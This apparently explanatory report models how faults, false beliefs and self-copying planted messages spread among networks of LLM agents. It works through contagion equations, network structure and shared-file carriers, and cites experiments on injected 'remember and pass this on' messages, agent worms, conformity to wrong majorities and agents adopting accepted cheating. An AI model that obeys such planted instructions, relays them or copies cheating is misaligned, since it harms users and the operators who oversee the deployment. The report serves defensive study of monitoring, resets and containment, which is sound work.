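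Hidden influence may not be robust. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning disappears when developers retrain all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. The effect also depends on context. In one test, a Qwen model named wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in training, but in only 13% with no system prompt, compared with 9% before training. Influence through messages works differently, so its sensitivity to context needs to be tested separately.

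### When one exposure is not enough

The equations so far assume that each exposure has the same chance of success, however many came before it. The probability of adoption after k exposures is then

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each exposure independently has probability q = 0.1 of causing adoption, the chance of adopting is 10% after one exposure, 19% after two and 27% after three. The sociologists Damon Centola and Michael Macy contrasted this simple contagion with complex contagion, in which adoption needs reinforcement from several sources. Someone may catch a cold from one colleague but join a risky protest only after several friends have joined. Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts combined the two in one model, where each person adds up recent doses of exposure and adopts when the total passes a threshold, so contagion is simple if a single dose can be enough.

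An exponent h in the SIS equation gives a rough version of the difference. With I as the infected share of the population,

dI/dt = βI^h(1 − I) − γI

Let b = β/γ. For h = 1 this is the ordinary SIS model, and b is R. For h = 2, adoption requires about two infected contacts at once, so when the infected share I is small, there are about bI new infections per recovery. The fault then grows only if b is above 100 at an infected share of 1%, or above 1,000 at 0.1%. In a large population, a single infected agent therefore cannot start an outbreak at any realistic contact rate, and there is no invasion threshold in the usual sense.

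A fault can still persist if enough agents have it at the start. New infections balance recoveries when bI(1 − I) = 1, which has two solutions:

I = ½ × [1 ± √(1 − 4/b)]

The smaller solution is the share that must be infected at the start, and the larger one is where the infected share eventually settles.

| b | Share that must be infected at the start | Share infected in the long run |
|---|---|---|
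| Below 4 | No share is enough | 0% |
| 5 | 28% | 72% |
| 6 | 21% | 79% |
| 10 | 11% | 89% |

The number of adopters at the start can thus matter more than the contact rate. With b = 5, even a small outbreak would grow to 80% of the population under simple contagion if it survived its first few generations, but under complex contagion an outbreak that begins with 20% of the agents dies out.

Steady seeding brings back a contact-rate threshold, but the infected share now jumps up at one value of b and drops back at a much lower one. Suppose errors infect 2% of the clean agents during the average length of an infection. As b rises slowly from zero, the infected share stays at about 4% or less until b reaches 13.5, then jumps to 92%. If b then falls slowly, the share stays high until b drops below 3.9, where it falls from 49% to about 2%. At b = 8, a deployment could therefore have 2% or 85%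 of its agents infected, depending on whether b rose to 8 from near zero or fell to 8 from above 13.5. Physicists call this dependence on the past hysteresis.

### How agents respond to several sources

In *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) tested directly for such a threshold. In a simulated evacuation, 24 agents running on gemini-3.1-flash-lite received descriptions of their neighbors' faces, gestures, voices and movements about every three seconds and updated their own emotional state. Averaged over 20 runs, the share of alarmed agents rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then settled at 22% once the agents had reached safety. The SIS model fitted this curve with an error of 0.076, compared with 0.128 for the SIR model, in which agents cannot catch alarm twice. Adding the exponent h left the error at 0.076, and the best-fitting value of h was close to 1.

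This is evidence for simple contagion, but it is not strong. Individual runs ended with anywhere from 0% to 76% of the agents alarmed, and averaging runs that tip with runs that do not can produce a smooth curve. The setting also alarmed agents directly. In a version with an ambiguous alarm and no panicked agent at the start, even an emotionally stable crowd was in the alarmed range in 30% of its updates. The fitted equations omit this direct effect, which can start an outbreak whatever the value of h. Neither model reproduced both the early peak and the later plateau.

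Contact clearly mattered, though. When Durupinar placed agents in a narrow lane with four panicked ones at one end, the others were alarmed 60% of the time. That fell to 9% when the agents could not perceive each other's expressions. With gpt-4o-mini in place of Gemini, alarm never spread in 20 runs, because the panicked agents hardly showed it. As with messages left in ordinary files, transmission failed, so the result is not evidence of how readily gpt-4o-mini adopts alarm.

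Experiments that vary the number of agreeing peers point towards complex contagion. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) told agents how many of their ten peers accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature, and asked whether they accepted it too. As the number of accepting peers increased, the probability of acceptance followed an S-shaped curve, low at first and then rising steeply. For a plausible forecast, the probability reached 50% with three accepting peers if the peers were described as experts, and with 9.4 if they were described as unreliable. Agents instructed to be credulous accepted a forecast after a single endorsement, and those instructed to be skeptical never accepted it.

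Banerjee and Moghaddas then connected 30 such agents in networks with equal numbers of links. Forecasts near the tipping point reached 67% of the agents on average when neighbors tended to share neighbors, and 43% when the links were mostly random. With a second model, the figures were 83% and 65%. Complex contagion predicts this difference, because an agent whose neighbors know each other is more likely to hear the same claim from several of them. Under simple contagion, these repeated exposures add little.

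This study's standard instructions told agents to accept a claim if enough trusted peers did, so the S-shape may partly reflect agents following that instruction. The study also tested only two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), Baumann and Starnini instructed agents running on the small model Mistral 7B to maximize engagement on social media. They told the agents how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, and asked whether they would share it too. When one of three contacts had shared it, the probability that an agent would share it was 82% for a post about gun rights and at most 23% for each of three other posts. How close a model comes to simple contagion can therefore vary widely with the message.

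Clean contacts also reduced the effect of infected ones. An agent with 20 contacts became more likely than not to share a post once about six or seven of them had shared it, while an agent with 152 contacts needed 12 to 18. This supports the earlier objection to treating q as fixed when agents gain more links.

In networks of 1,000 agents, Baumann and Starnini found the kind of jumps that complex contagion predicts. When agents had five contacts on average, or when a few agents were highly connected, a post reached most of the population only if enough agents shared it at the start. This threshold ranged from 6% to 21% of agents, depending on the post and the network. With two contacts on average, three posts spread gradually further as the starting share rose. The gun post jumped to 73% of the population from a start of 1.6%, because agents often shared it after only one of their contacts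 had. Agents could not withdraw a post after sharing it, so these results show how cascades start but cannot show whether there is hysteresis.

Studies of conformity usually test only one point on the adoption curve. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight models questions with a correct answer and showed them seven peers who all gave the same wrong one. On average, the models switched from their own answer to the majority's in 13.3% of cases, or 6.7% when they reasoned step by step first. If the seven exposures acted independently, 13.3% would correspond to q = 2% per peer, and R would reach 1 at 50 recipients. If the models respond only to a large majority, q for one exposure could be zero. Testing only with seven unanimous peers cannot show whether the exposures act independently or only a large majority has an effect.

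*CONCAT* (2026) reports that, in earlier conformity research, repeated wrong answers could mislead a model, while larger models and models with a confident first answer resisted better. Soffer and colleagues also found that models conformed less on tasks they could solve. A deployment's average q may therefore be much lower than its q on hard problems, where agents have most reason to consult each other.

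The results probably conflict because the contacts contained different things. In Vaid's experiment, agents saw cheating that had been accepted, and one example was usually enough for them to adopt it. In RogueHandoff-20, agents inherited a task already under way, and one piece of inherited work was often enough. In the experiments on temperature forecasts and political posts, agents learned little more than how many others agreed, which would explain why the number mattered.

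Many faults may spread through single exposures but spread much more easily through repeated ones. Suppose one exposure convinces 5% of agents and two convince 60%. The single exposures determine R, which reaches 1 at 20 recipients per infected agent. Keeping R below 1 protects against a fault that starts in one agent, but a fault that starts in many at once, for example through a shared flaw, could sustain itself with far fewer than 20 recipients because more agents would be exposed twice. Operators can check for this effect by exposing agents to one, two and three sources and comparing the results with 1 − (1 − q)^k, the share expected to be convinced by k sources if each independently convinces an agent with probability q.

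### Recovery and relapse

In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, the warning that prevented adoption could also end existing infections. In many meetings, the warned agent persuaded its infected partner to remove the message from its instructions, so contact cured infections as well as spreading them. Some of these partners also added a warning of their own.

This changes the role of the contact rate. Suppose a share w of the agents have the warning and never become infected, and a meeting with one of them cures an infected agent with probability h. If c is the rate of meetings and γ the rate of recovery for other reasons, then

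R = c(1 − w)q / (γ + cwh)

More meetings now also shorten each infection, so R cannot rise above (1 − w)q/(wh), however large c is. If q and h are both 0.5, warning half of the agents keeps R below 1 at every contact rate. If warned agents only protected themselves, h would be zero and enough contact would always raise R above 1.

An inspector that checks messages and corrects their senders has a similar effect. If it catches a share a of the false messages before anyone reads them, and each catch corrects the sender, R is cq(1 − a)/(γ + ca), which can never exceed q(1 − a)/a. For q = 0.1, catching one false message in eleven is enough to keep R below 1 at any contact rate. An inspector that blocks messages without correcting the sender only lowers q to q(1 − a), and the sender keeps sending false messages. The correlated errors described earlier also limit what an inspector can catch when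 it runs on the same model as the agents it inspects.

Giving an agent the right answer may not stop it from conforming to a wrong majority. In classic experiments with people, one correct ally reduced conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. Soffer and colleagues tested models, labeling them and their peers as AI or human, or as members of arbitrary blue or green groups. When the majority and the ally both came from the model's own group, conformity was 16.4%, almost the same as the 16.7% without an ally. When the ally came from the other group, conformity rose to 21.4%. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these group effects. An inspector that agents regard as an outsider might therefore increase conformity among agents that answer without reasoning.

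Durupinar's evacuation also shows that correction by peers can be weak. Replacing four of the ordinary agents with calm ones, which called out reassurance in every update, reduced the share of time that the rest of the crowd spent alarmed from 77% to 69%. The calm agents had to compete with frightened neighbors, whereas a warned agent in the chain experiment talked to its infected partner with no other agent involved.

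Recovered agents can relapse in two ways. They can catch the fault again from someone else, as agents in the evacuation did, and the SIS model already includes this. They can also pick it up again from their own notes without any new contact, which in effect prolongs the first infection. If this happens after a share r of recoveries, an agent has 1/(1 − r) infected periods on average for each time it catches the fault from another agent, and

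R with relapse = R/(1 − r)

An R of 0.7 becomes 1.17 if 40% of recoveries end in relapse. Wiping the context did not cure the infected agents in the chain experiment, because they reloaded the message from their files at the start of the next session.

Recovery can also depend on how many other agents still have the fault. Banerjee and Moghaddas gave some agents a permanent belief in a forecast, increased their number until everyone accepted it, and then removed the permanent believers again. The rest continued to believe it, even when the forecast was implausible. If agents recover at a rate proportional to the share of clean agents around them, the SIS equation becomes

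dI/dt = (β − γ)I(1 − I)

The threshold is still β = γ, or R = 1, but above it the fault spreads to the whole population instead of settling at a fraction 1 − 1/R of it.

How many agents an operator has to reset therefore depends on the kind of contagion. Under simple contagion with R above 1, the operator has to reset every infected agent, because even one left infected can restart the outbreak unless the others have gained some immunity. Under complex contagion, a partial reset can work if it is large and quick. At b = 6 in the earlier table, the fault would die out on its own if the operator cut the infected share from 79% to below 21% at once. Resetting a few agents at a time would achieve little, because they would soon adopt the fault again from the majority.

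## Hubs, teams and one-way links

Which agents an operator resets can matter as much as how many, because some agents reach far more readers than others. Homogeneous mixing leaves out these differences, but models of large agent populations have still used it, partly because it makes the threshold easy to calculate.

### What random mixing predicts

An early example comes from Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, who simulated up to a million agents. In each round, the agents pair up at random and one agent in each pair puts a question to the other. An infected questioner infects a clean answerer with probability q, but an infected answerer cannot infect its questioner. Each infected agent recovers with probability γ per round. An agent asks in half of the rounds on average, so the infected share I follows

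dI/dt = ½qI(1 − I) − γI

This is the SIS model with R = q/(2γ), so the fault persists only if q is above 2γ, in which case the infected share settles at 1 − 2γ/q. The size of the population hardly affects how long the fault takes to spread. If every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers, a fault that starts in one agent needs only about 14 more rounds to spread through a billion agents than through a million.

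*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar model to project how a self-copying message would spread among 40,000 agents on the OpenClaw platform. It assumes that each agent has five contacts per interaction cycle and that operators clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle. In the paper's tests, adoption ranged from 40% to 84% depending on the language model. These inputs give an R of 21 to 32, with 95% to 97% of agents infected in the long run. The earlier formula cq/γ would give an R of 40 to 84. The difference comes from how the paper converts probabilities per cycle into continuous rates.

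If operators clean up half of the infected agents in each cycle, the projected long-run share falls to between 37% and 58%. At the average adoption rate of 63%, the fault then dies out if agents have one contact per cycle and persists if they have two or more. The result for one contact depends on when cleanup happens, because cq/γ is 1.26 for the same case, which is above the threshold of 1 and implies that the fault persists. In that formula, every newly infected agent acts at least once before cleanup, whereas in the projection operators in effect clean up some agents in the same cycle they catch the fault.

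The high values of R also depend on agents constantly meeting new partners. An infection that lasts 20 cycles, with five contacts in each, gives an agent 100 chances to infect someone. If the agent kept the same five partners throughout, R could not exceed 5, even if adoption were certain and there were no cleanup.

### Unequal contact

*Thresholds for virus spread on networks* points out that, on a general network, every node could cause a different number of infections. R therefore depends on which agents the fault tends to reach.

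Suppose links run both ways and an infected agent passes the fault along each of its links with probability T before it recovers. P(k) is the share of agents with k links, and ⟨k⟩ is the mean number of links. An agent with 20 links is ten times as likely to be at the end of a randomly chosen link as an agent with two. Early in an outbreak, the share of newly infected agents that have k links is therefore kP(k)/⟨k⟩ and not P(k). Each of them infects about Tk others, so

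R = Σ Tk × kP(k)/⟨k⟩ = T⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩

*The interplay of network structure and correlated infectious traits in epidemic models* (Gupta and Landry, 2026) gives the same result with β/γ in place of T. An equivalent form of the formula is R = T⟨k⟩(1 + CV²), where CV is the standard deviation of k divided by its mean. If partners never change, one of an infected agent's links leads back to whoever infected it, so ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ − 1 replaces ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ in the formula.

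The table compares two networks with the same average amount of contact.

| | Even network | Uneven network |
|---|---|---|
| Links per agent | 10 for all agents | 5 for 90% of agents, 55 for 10% |
| Mean of k | 10 | 10 |
| Mean of k² | 100 | 325 |
| R at T = 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.63 |

In the uneven network, the hubs, which are the best-connected tenth of the agents, hold 55% of all link ends, so they account for more than half of early infections. An operator who planted faults in randomly chosen agents and counted direct infections would find an average of 0.5 per planted fault in both networks, and would miss that the uneven network is above the threshold.

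Unequal contact makes outbreaks possible at lower adoption rates, but it also makes them smaller than they would be with homogeneous mixing and the same R. If recovered agents stay immune, an outbreak that takes hold in the uneven network eventually reaches 67% of the hubs and 10% of the other agents, or 15% of the population, compared with about two-thirds under homogeneous mixing. In this model, the chance that an outbreak takes hold is also 67% if the fault starts in a hub and 10% if it starts in an ordinary agent. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), which measured early R values of 1.3 to 2.1 for spread through shared files, also reports that an agent's position in the network affects how far the infection spreads.

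When the number of links per agent varies widely, the threshold can approach zero as the population grows. A standard example is a network of N agents in which the fraction with k links, P(k), is proportional to k^−2.5, every agent has at least four links, and no agent has more than √N.

| Agents (N) | Mean of k | ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ | T at which R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7 | 10.5 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 9 | 18.8 | 5.3% |
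| 1 million | 10 | 59 | 1.7% |
| 100 million | 10 | 188 | 0.5% |

The mean settles near 10 because agents with many links are rare. The mean of k² keeps growing as the maximum k increases, because squaring gives the largest hubs so much weight. In an infinite network of this kind, any T above zero would put R above 1. If P(k) falls much faster, as k^−5, the ratio stays at about 5.3 at any network size, so the threshold remains.

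Agent networks are unlikely to reach this extreme. A hub that divides a fixed number of messages among its readers doesn't spread more faults by having more readers, and a context window limits how many sources an agent can read. Neither limit restricts how many agents can read a single post, but the author of a widely read post is easily infected only if it also reads a lot.

In small networks, chance blurs the threshold, as it did in the 32-agent simulations described earlier. A group of 20 agents may have only one or two hubs, and an outbreak can end before it reaches them.

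The formula can be wrong in small networks too, because it assumes that links join agents at random. Suppose one hub is linked to nine agents that have no other links. The mean of k is 1.8 and the mean of k² is 9, so the formula gives R = 5T. The largest eigenvalue gives R = 3T, because every second infection in a chain comes from an agent with only one link.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

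*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent's position in a network affects its influence on the population. The agents play the naming game, in which two agents meet, each says one of two words, and both score if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. Running live models would have been too slow, so the researchers used policies from an earlier study. Each policy records how likely a model is to choose each word for every possible memory, and the models were Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

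In runs with 1,000 to 100,000 agents, populations usually settled on one word, although sparse networks could take up to 12 times as long as a fully connected one. Passaro and colleagues then started 10,000 agents with an established word and made some of them, the committed agents, always use the other. They looked for the smallest share of committed agents that made the population switch in at least half of the runs.

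The table gives the median for the most uneven network, which has the k^−2.5 distribution described above. The last column is calculated from that distribution.

| Position of the committed agents | Share of agents needed | Their share of all link ends |
|---|---|---|
| Most links | 2.6% | 16% |
| Random | 16.0% | 16% |
| Fewest links | 34.9% | 17% |

The last column suggests that the population switches when committed agents hold about a sixth of the link ends, regardless of their position in the network. A few hubs can hold that share. The pattern also holds in a more even network, where the medians were 6.4%, 12.8% and 15.4%, each corresponding to about 13% of link ends. The committed agents' share of contacts is therefore more informative than their number.

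Tests with homogeneous mixing can overstate how robust a population is. With Phi-4 policies and randomly placed agents, overturning an established word took a committed minority of 26% to 29% in the fully connected network, but 10% to 13% when each agent had four links. The threshold was also lower with four links for GPT-4o, but the difference was smaller. For Llama, when the established word was the one the model was biased toward, the threshold was higher with four links (31%) than in the fully connected network (24%). The networks followed the expected order in five of the eight combinations of model and direction.

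These results concern conventions rather than faults, since neither word is wrong. An agent gains from switching only if enough of its partners use the other word, which makes the game closer to complex contagion, whereas a persuasive error may need only one exposure to spread. The committed agents also never recover, so the shares in the table are not estimates of R or of the number of mistaken agents a deployment can tolerate.

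### Contact inside and between teams

Agents often work in teams whose members read each other's output far more than outsiders' output. *Epidemics with Two Levels of Mixing* (Ball, Mollison and Scalia-Tomba, 1997) analyzes this arrangement for a population of many groups. In its model, an infected individual infects an average of R_L others within its group and R_G in the population at large.

When a fault enters a team of agents, it infects μ members on average before it dies out there. Each of these members infects R_G agents elsewhere, and early on nearly all of them are in teams that the fault has not yet reached. One infected team therefore leads to

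R* = μR_G

newly infected teams, and the fault can spread through the whole population if R* is above 1. Because R* counts teams, its size is not comparable with that of R for individual agents.

The value of μ depends on whether the team is above its own threshold. If R_L is below 1, outbreaks within a large team stay small and μ is about 1/(1 − R_L). If R_L is above 1, an outbreak takes hold with probability z and then infects a share z of the n members, so μ is about nz². The table is for teams of 1,000 agents.

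| R_L | Average outbreak in a team (μ) | R* if R_G = 0.01 | R* if R_G = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 340 | 3.4 | 200 |
| 3 | 880 | 8.8 | 530 |

When contact between teams is rare (R_G = 0.01), contact within teams (R_L) makes little difference until R_L passes 1. Beyond that point, strong contact within teams can sustain an outbreak even when contact between teams is very rare. At R_L = 3, one infection outside the team for every 880 infected agents is enough to sustain it.

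When teams exchange work often (R_G = 0.6), contact inside them matters well below their own threshold. R* passes 1 at R_L = 0.4, even though a fault then infects fewer than two members of a team on average. The claim that contact within a group is nearly irrelevant below a threshold therefore holds here only if the groups have little contact with each other. This agrees with the school model, where strong coupling removed the flat part of the curve.

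Small teams behave differently because μ cannot exceed the number of members. In teams of five with R_G = 0.1, R* is at most 0.5, so no amount of contact inside the teams can make the fault spread through the deployment. In teams of 20 with the same R_G, the fault can spread if it infects more than ten members of a team on average.

The same model can help decide where to place protection, such as the warnings that made agents nearly immune in the experiments described earlier. Ball and colleagues compare two ways of vaccinating 80% of a population divided into groups of 1,000, with R_L = 3 and R_G = 1. Vaccinating everyone in 80% of the groups lowers R* from about 900 to 180, still far above the threshold. Vaccinating 80% of every group lowers R_L to 0.6 and μ to 2.5, and R* falls to 0.5. But if just 1% of the groups reach only 50% coverage, R* is above 1 again. An operator who can protect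 only some agents should therefore spread the protection across teams if the teams are above their own thresholds.

Contact between teams can also be so rare that an outbreak involving most of a team causes only a few infections outside it. *SIR epidemics in populations with large sub-communities* (Ball, Sirl and Trapman, 2022) shows that chance then affects the outcome even when every group is very large. Suppose a team outbreak causes three outside infections on average, each with a 50% chance of starting a large outbreak in its new team. R* is 1.5, but there is a 22% chance that no other team has a large outbreak. The same fault could therefore have very different outcomes in two identical deployments.

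### One-way links and delegation

The k² formula assumes that an agent with many readers also reads many others. Among agents, the two can be unrelated. Let k_in be the number of agents that an agent reads and k_out the number that read it. Its chance of catching a fault is proportional to k_in and the number of others it infects is proportional to k_out, so

R = T⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k⟩

where ⟨k⟩ is the mean number of readers, which equals the mean number of sources. In the example below, a tenth of the agents have 55 readers each, the rest have 5, and T is 0.05.

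| What agents read | ⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k⟩ | R |
|---|---|---|
| Widely read agents read 55 others, the rest read 5 | 32.5 | 1.63 |
| Every agent reads 10 others | 10 | 0.5 |
| Widely read agents read nothing, the rest read 11 on average | 5 | 0.25 |

Hubs, the agents that many others read, raise R only if they also read a lot themselves. Gupta and Landry find the same principle for individuals who differ in how easily they catch an infection and how easily they pass it on. In a network without hubs, R depends on the average product of the two traits, so it is higher when the individuals who catch the infection easily also pass it on easily. A widely read agent that reads nothing can still do harm. If it makes an error itself, it directly infects 2.75 others on average.

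A strict hierarchy is the extreme case of one-way links. Suppose a lead agent instructs five managers and each manager instructs five workers, with no reports going back up, so a fault in a worker can't spread. If each recipient adopts a fault in its instructions with probability 0.9, a fault in the lead infects an average of 4.5 managers and 20.25 workers, or about 26 of the 31 agents including the lead.

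R is zero in this hierarchy because no chain of infections can return to a level it has already passed. Every chain ends within two steps, and all eigenvalues of the next-generation matrix are zero. Outbreak size changes gradually with the adoption probability, with no invasion threshold. Halving that probability reduces an outbreak that starts in the lead to about eight agents. The average outbreak size understates the risk from the lead, since a fault that starts in a randomly chosen agent infects only 2.5 agents on average, including the first. For a hierarchy, the number of agents below each position is a better guide to this risk than R.

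Most delegation involves some feedback, because subagents return results. Suppose an infected subordinate's report infects its superior with probability 0.1, and the superior has recovered from any earlier infection by the time the report arrives. For a hierarchy with L levels and five subordinates per superior, the largest eigenvalue is

R = 2√(5 × 0.9 × 0.1) × cos(π/(L + 1))

This gives an R of 0.67 for two levels, 0.95 for three and 1.09 for four. Agents that can catch a fault again after recovering could therefore keep it going in a four-level hierarchy, even though only one report in ten passes it upwards. The calculation is rough for a single hierarchy, because averages are unreliable with only one lead at the top. It also overstates R if superiors recover slowly, because a report cannot infect an agent that still has the fault.

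### The contact structure of Moltbook

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, provides a public record of who responds to whom. A comment shows that the commenter read the post, so exposure runs from poster to commenter. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) mapped these links among 14,067 agents during the site's first 12 days. Only 1.0% of the links ran in both directions.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found that 19.7% of links were two-way in Moltbook's first three and a half days. Holtz included replies to comments, whereas Price and colleagues could see only comments on posts, and at most 100 per post, so their figure is a lower bound. Even 19.7% is below the 30% to 70% that Holtz cites for some human social networks. A fault can also return to an agent through a longer loop, so the low share of two-way links does not make Moltbook a strict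 hierarchy.

Contact was very uneven. In Holtz's data, agents replied to an average of 11.7 others, but the median agent replied to one. In the network that Price and colleagues mapped, one agent commented on posts by 3,473 others, while no agent drew comments from more than 423. The agents that commented most widely were rarely the ones that attracted the most comments. No agent was in both the top 20 by one network measure of commenting and the top 20 by the matching measure of attracting comments.

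This separation limits how much the hubs raise R. If reading and being read were unrelated, ⟨k_in k_out⟩/⟨k⟩ would equal the mean number of links, about 7.8. One prominent agent received comments from 288 others but commented on posts by only 12, and it adds 0.03 to the ratio. The agent with 423 commenters also commented on posts by 401 others, and it adds about 1.6. A few agents that both read and reach many others could therefore account for much of the potential for spread. They may be hard to monitor, because *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no stable set of central agents over roughly the same period.

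The largest of these datasets covers 174,458 active agents from January to March 2026. Lu, Meng and colleagues (2026) used it in *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* to compare participation on Moltbook with human networks. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all participate equally and 1 when a single participant accounts for everything, was 0.863 for Moltbook and 0.371 for face-to-face contact at a conference. Inequality on Moltbook remained high after they removed the 66.1% of accounts they had flagged as probably coordinated.

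Lu and colleagues correct for uneven contact with the factor 1 + CV². This probably overstates the effect on Moltbook, because it assumes that the agents that reach many others also read many others. They also argue that hubs prevent shared norms from spreading, because agents in conversations around a hub get little reinforcement from several sources. That argument applies to complex contagion, but a fault that needs only one exposure could spread more easily through the same hubs.

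The evidence for separate communities on Moltbook is mixed. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, found that the network divides into clusters more clearly than random networks that keep each agent's number of links. But about 70% of the links that Price and colleagues recorded ran between clusters, so contact between groups was common. Paths were also short, averaging 2.91 steps between two agents in Holtz's network and 3.44 in the smaller network in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026). A fault could therefore reach distant agents in a few steps.

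Comment records miss agents that read a post without responding, so they understate contact. They are probably a better measure of how often agents pass something on, and by that measure activity was limited. Price and colleagues found that nearly half of the accounts they observed had posted or commented only once, and Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. That may be one reason Papadopoulos and colleagues found no clear case of a self-spreading idea succeeding on the site.

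## Spread through shared files and message boards

A post, file or memory entry is a carrier if it keeps exposing new readers to a fault after its author has stopped. A post can do this even if it draws no reply. Carriers break two assumptions behind R = cq/γ. The first is that an infected agent exposes others only while its infection lasts, but a file stays readable after its author has recovered or stopped running. The second is that contacts are separate meetings, but one file can reach fifty readers with no extra work by its author. If the author happens to leave the fault out of that file, none of the fifty is exposed.

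### Adding files to the model

The same difficulty arises with cholera, because people catch it from water that someone else contaminated days earlier. Modelers therefore add an environmental compartment for the contaminated water, and the same method works for files. Let F be the number of infected files in use. An infected agent writes f infected files per hour, each file gets v new readers per hour, and files drop out of use at rate δ, so a file lasts 1/δ hours on average. Direct contact continues at rate c as before.

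dI/dt = (cqI + vqF)S/N − γI,  dF/dt = fI − δF

Reading a file does not use it up, so readers do not appear as a loss in the second equation.

While nearly all agents are clean, an infected agent infects cq/γ others directly. It also writes f/γ files before it recovers, and each file infects vq/δ readers before it drops out of use. Therefore

R = cq/γ + (f/γ) × (vq/δ)

Without direct contact between agents, doubling the time that files stay in use raises R exactly as much as doubling the length of infections. A deployment could therefore cross the invasion threshold because nobody removes old files. This assumes that agents keep reading old files. If each agent reads a fixed number of files, each file gets fewer readers as the collection grows, and v falls.

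The next-generation matrix of Wu and colleagues can include files as an extra type. With no direct contact it becomes

| | Caused by one infected agent | Caused by one infected file |
|---|---|---|
| New infected agents | 0 | vq/δ |
| New infected files | f/γ | 0 |

The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is √R, because the steps from agent to file and from file to agent are separate generations in the matrix. R and √R pass 1 at the same point, so the threshold is unaffected, but when R is 3, the eigenvalue is about 1.7. Here R always refers to the full cycle from agent to agent.

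### Why resetting agents can fail

Suppose agents are in contact only through files. An infection lasts 10 hours, during which the agent writes one infected file every 5 hours. Each file stays in use for 100 hours and gets a new reader every 20 hours, and 30% of readers adopt the fault.

| Policy | Infected files per infected agent | Readers per file | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2 | 5 | 3.0 |
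| Reset agents after 5 hours on average | 1 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Withdraw files after 30 hours on average | 2 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Reset after 5 hours and withdraw after 50 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.75 |

Resetting agents twice as soon halves R but leaves it above the threshold of 1. To get R below 1 by resets alone, the operator would have to end infections within about 3.3 hours.

Resetting every infected agent at once does worse, because the infected files remain. In the growing outbreak there are 7.7 infected files in use for every infected agent, so by the time 20 agents are infected, about 155 files are too. If the operator resets only the 20 agents, each infected file will still reach five more readers on average and infect 1.5 of them. That makes about 230 new infections, not counting any that the newly infected agents cause. Deleting every infected file but leaving the agents also fails, since each infected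 agent will write two more.

An incomplete clean-up can also let the outbreak restart. The probability is 40% if the operator resets every agent but misses one file, and 92% if the operator misses five.

Spread through files is also slow, which can make it look less serious than it is. The outbreak in the example has an R of 3 and doubles every 44 hours. If the same R came from direct contact alone, the outbreak would double every 3.5 hours. Slow growth is therefore poor evidence that R is close to 1.

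### Assistants linked only by files

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) has the best measurements of this kind of spread. The study simulated 36 workplaces and social groups of 3 to 12 people, each with a personal assistant that had a private memory. The assistants could not message each other. They read, wrote and edited files when their users asked, and information passed between them only when one assistant read a file that another had written. The researchers planted a message in one file. It contained a statement, usually a harmless preference or a false belief, and a request to remember it and pass it on. They ran every setting twice with each of four models.

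An agent counts as infected in the table if its memory held the statement. In these main runs, an outside service restored the message to its full wording whenever an infected agent wrote a new file, so the results overstate how well the agents would have spread it on their own.

| Model | Adoption after reading an infected file | Agents infected by the end | Chance that a chain continues for another hop |
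|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 69% | 38% | 71% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 76% | 47% | 84% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94% | 85% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 98% | 98% |

Infected agents did not recover. The researchers found no measurable loss of the statement from the agents' memory over 15 time steps, which is longer than some of the runs lasted.

When a clean agent read a file, the chance that the file was infected ranged from 18% to 55% across the models. The researchers conclude that how often agents encounter infected files limits the spread more than resistance does. But this chance is partly a result of the spread, because it starts near zero in any outbreak and rises as infected agents write more files. A low average therefore does not show that agents read too little.

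Spread also depends on what infected agents write. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeated the statement in 83% to 86% of their new files, and the other two models did so about half as often. Multiplying this rate by the adoption probability gives about 0.3 for Luna and 0.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All four models followed the same reading and writing schedules, so the difference in reach must come from how the agents behaved. Failure to pass the message on limited the spread, as it did in the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, where agents that had saved a message in an ordinary file seldom mentioned it.

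A separate test on the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without the outside service, shows this more clearly. One planted file infected 21% of agents, on a stricter count that required both the statement and the request to pass it on. Agents that held the message left it out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and about 65% at the next two, though the later figures come from few files. The copies they did include were mostly intact.

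### Larger groups and superspreading

The researchers also built three settings with 30 agents and up to 60 time steps, planted three files in each, and ran each model once per setting. They traced which agents had infected which. The last column gives the dispersion parameter k, which is low when a few agents cause most infections. Estimates of k for SARS and Covid-19 range from about 0.1 to 0.6.

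| Model | Agents infected | R, agents infected by step 15 | R, steps 16 to 30 | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
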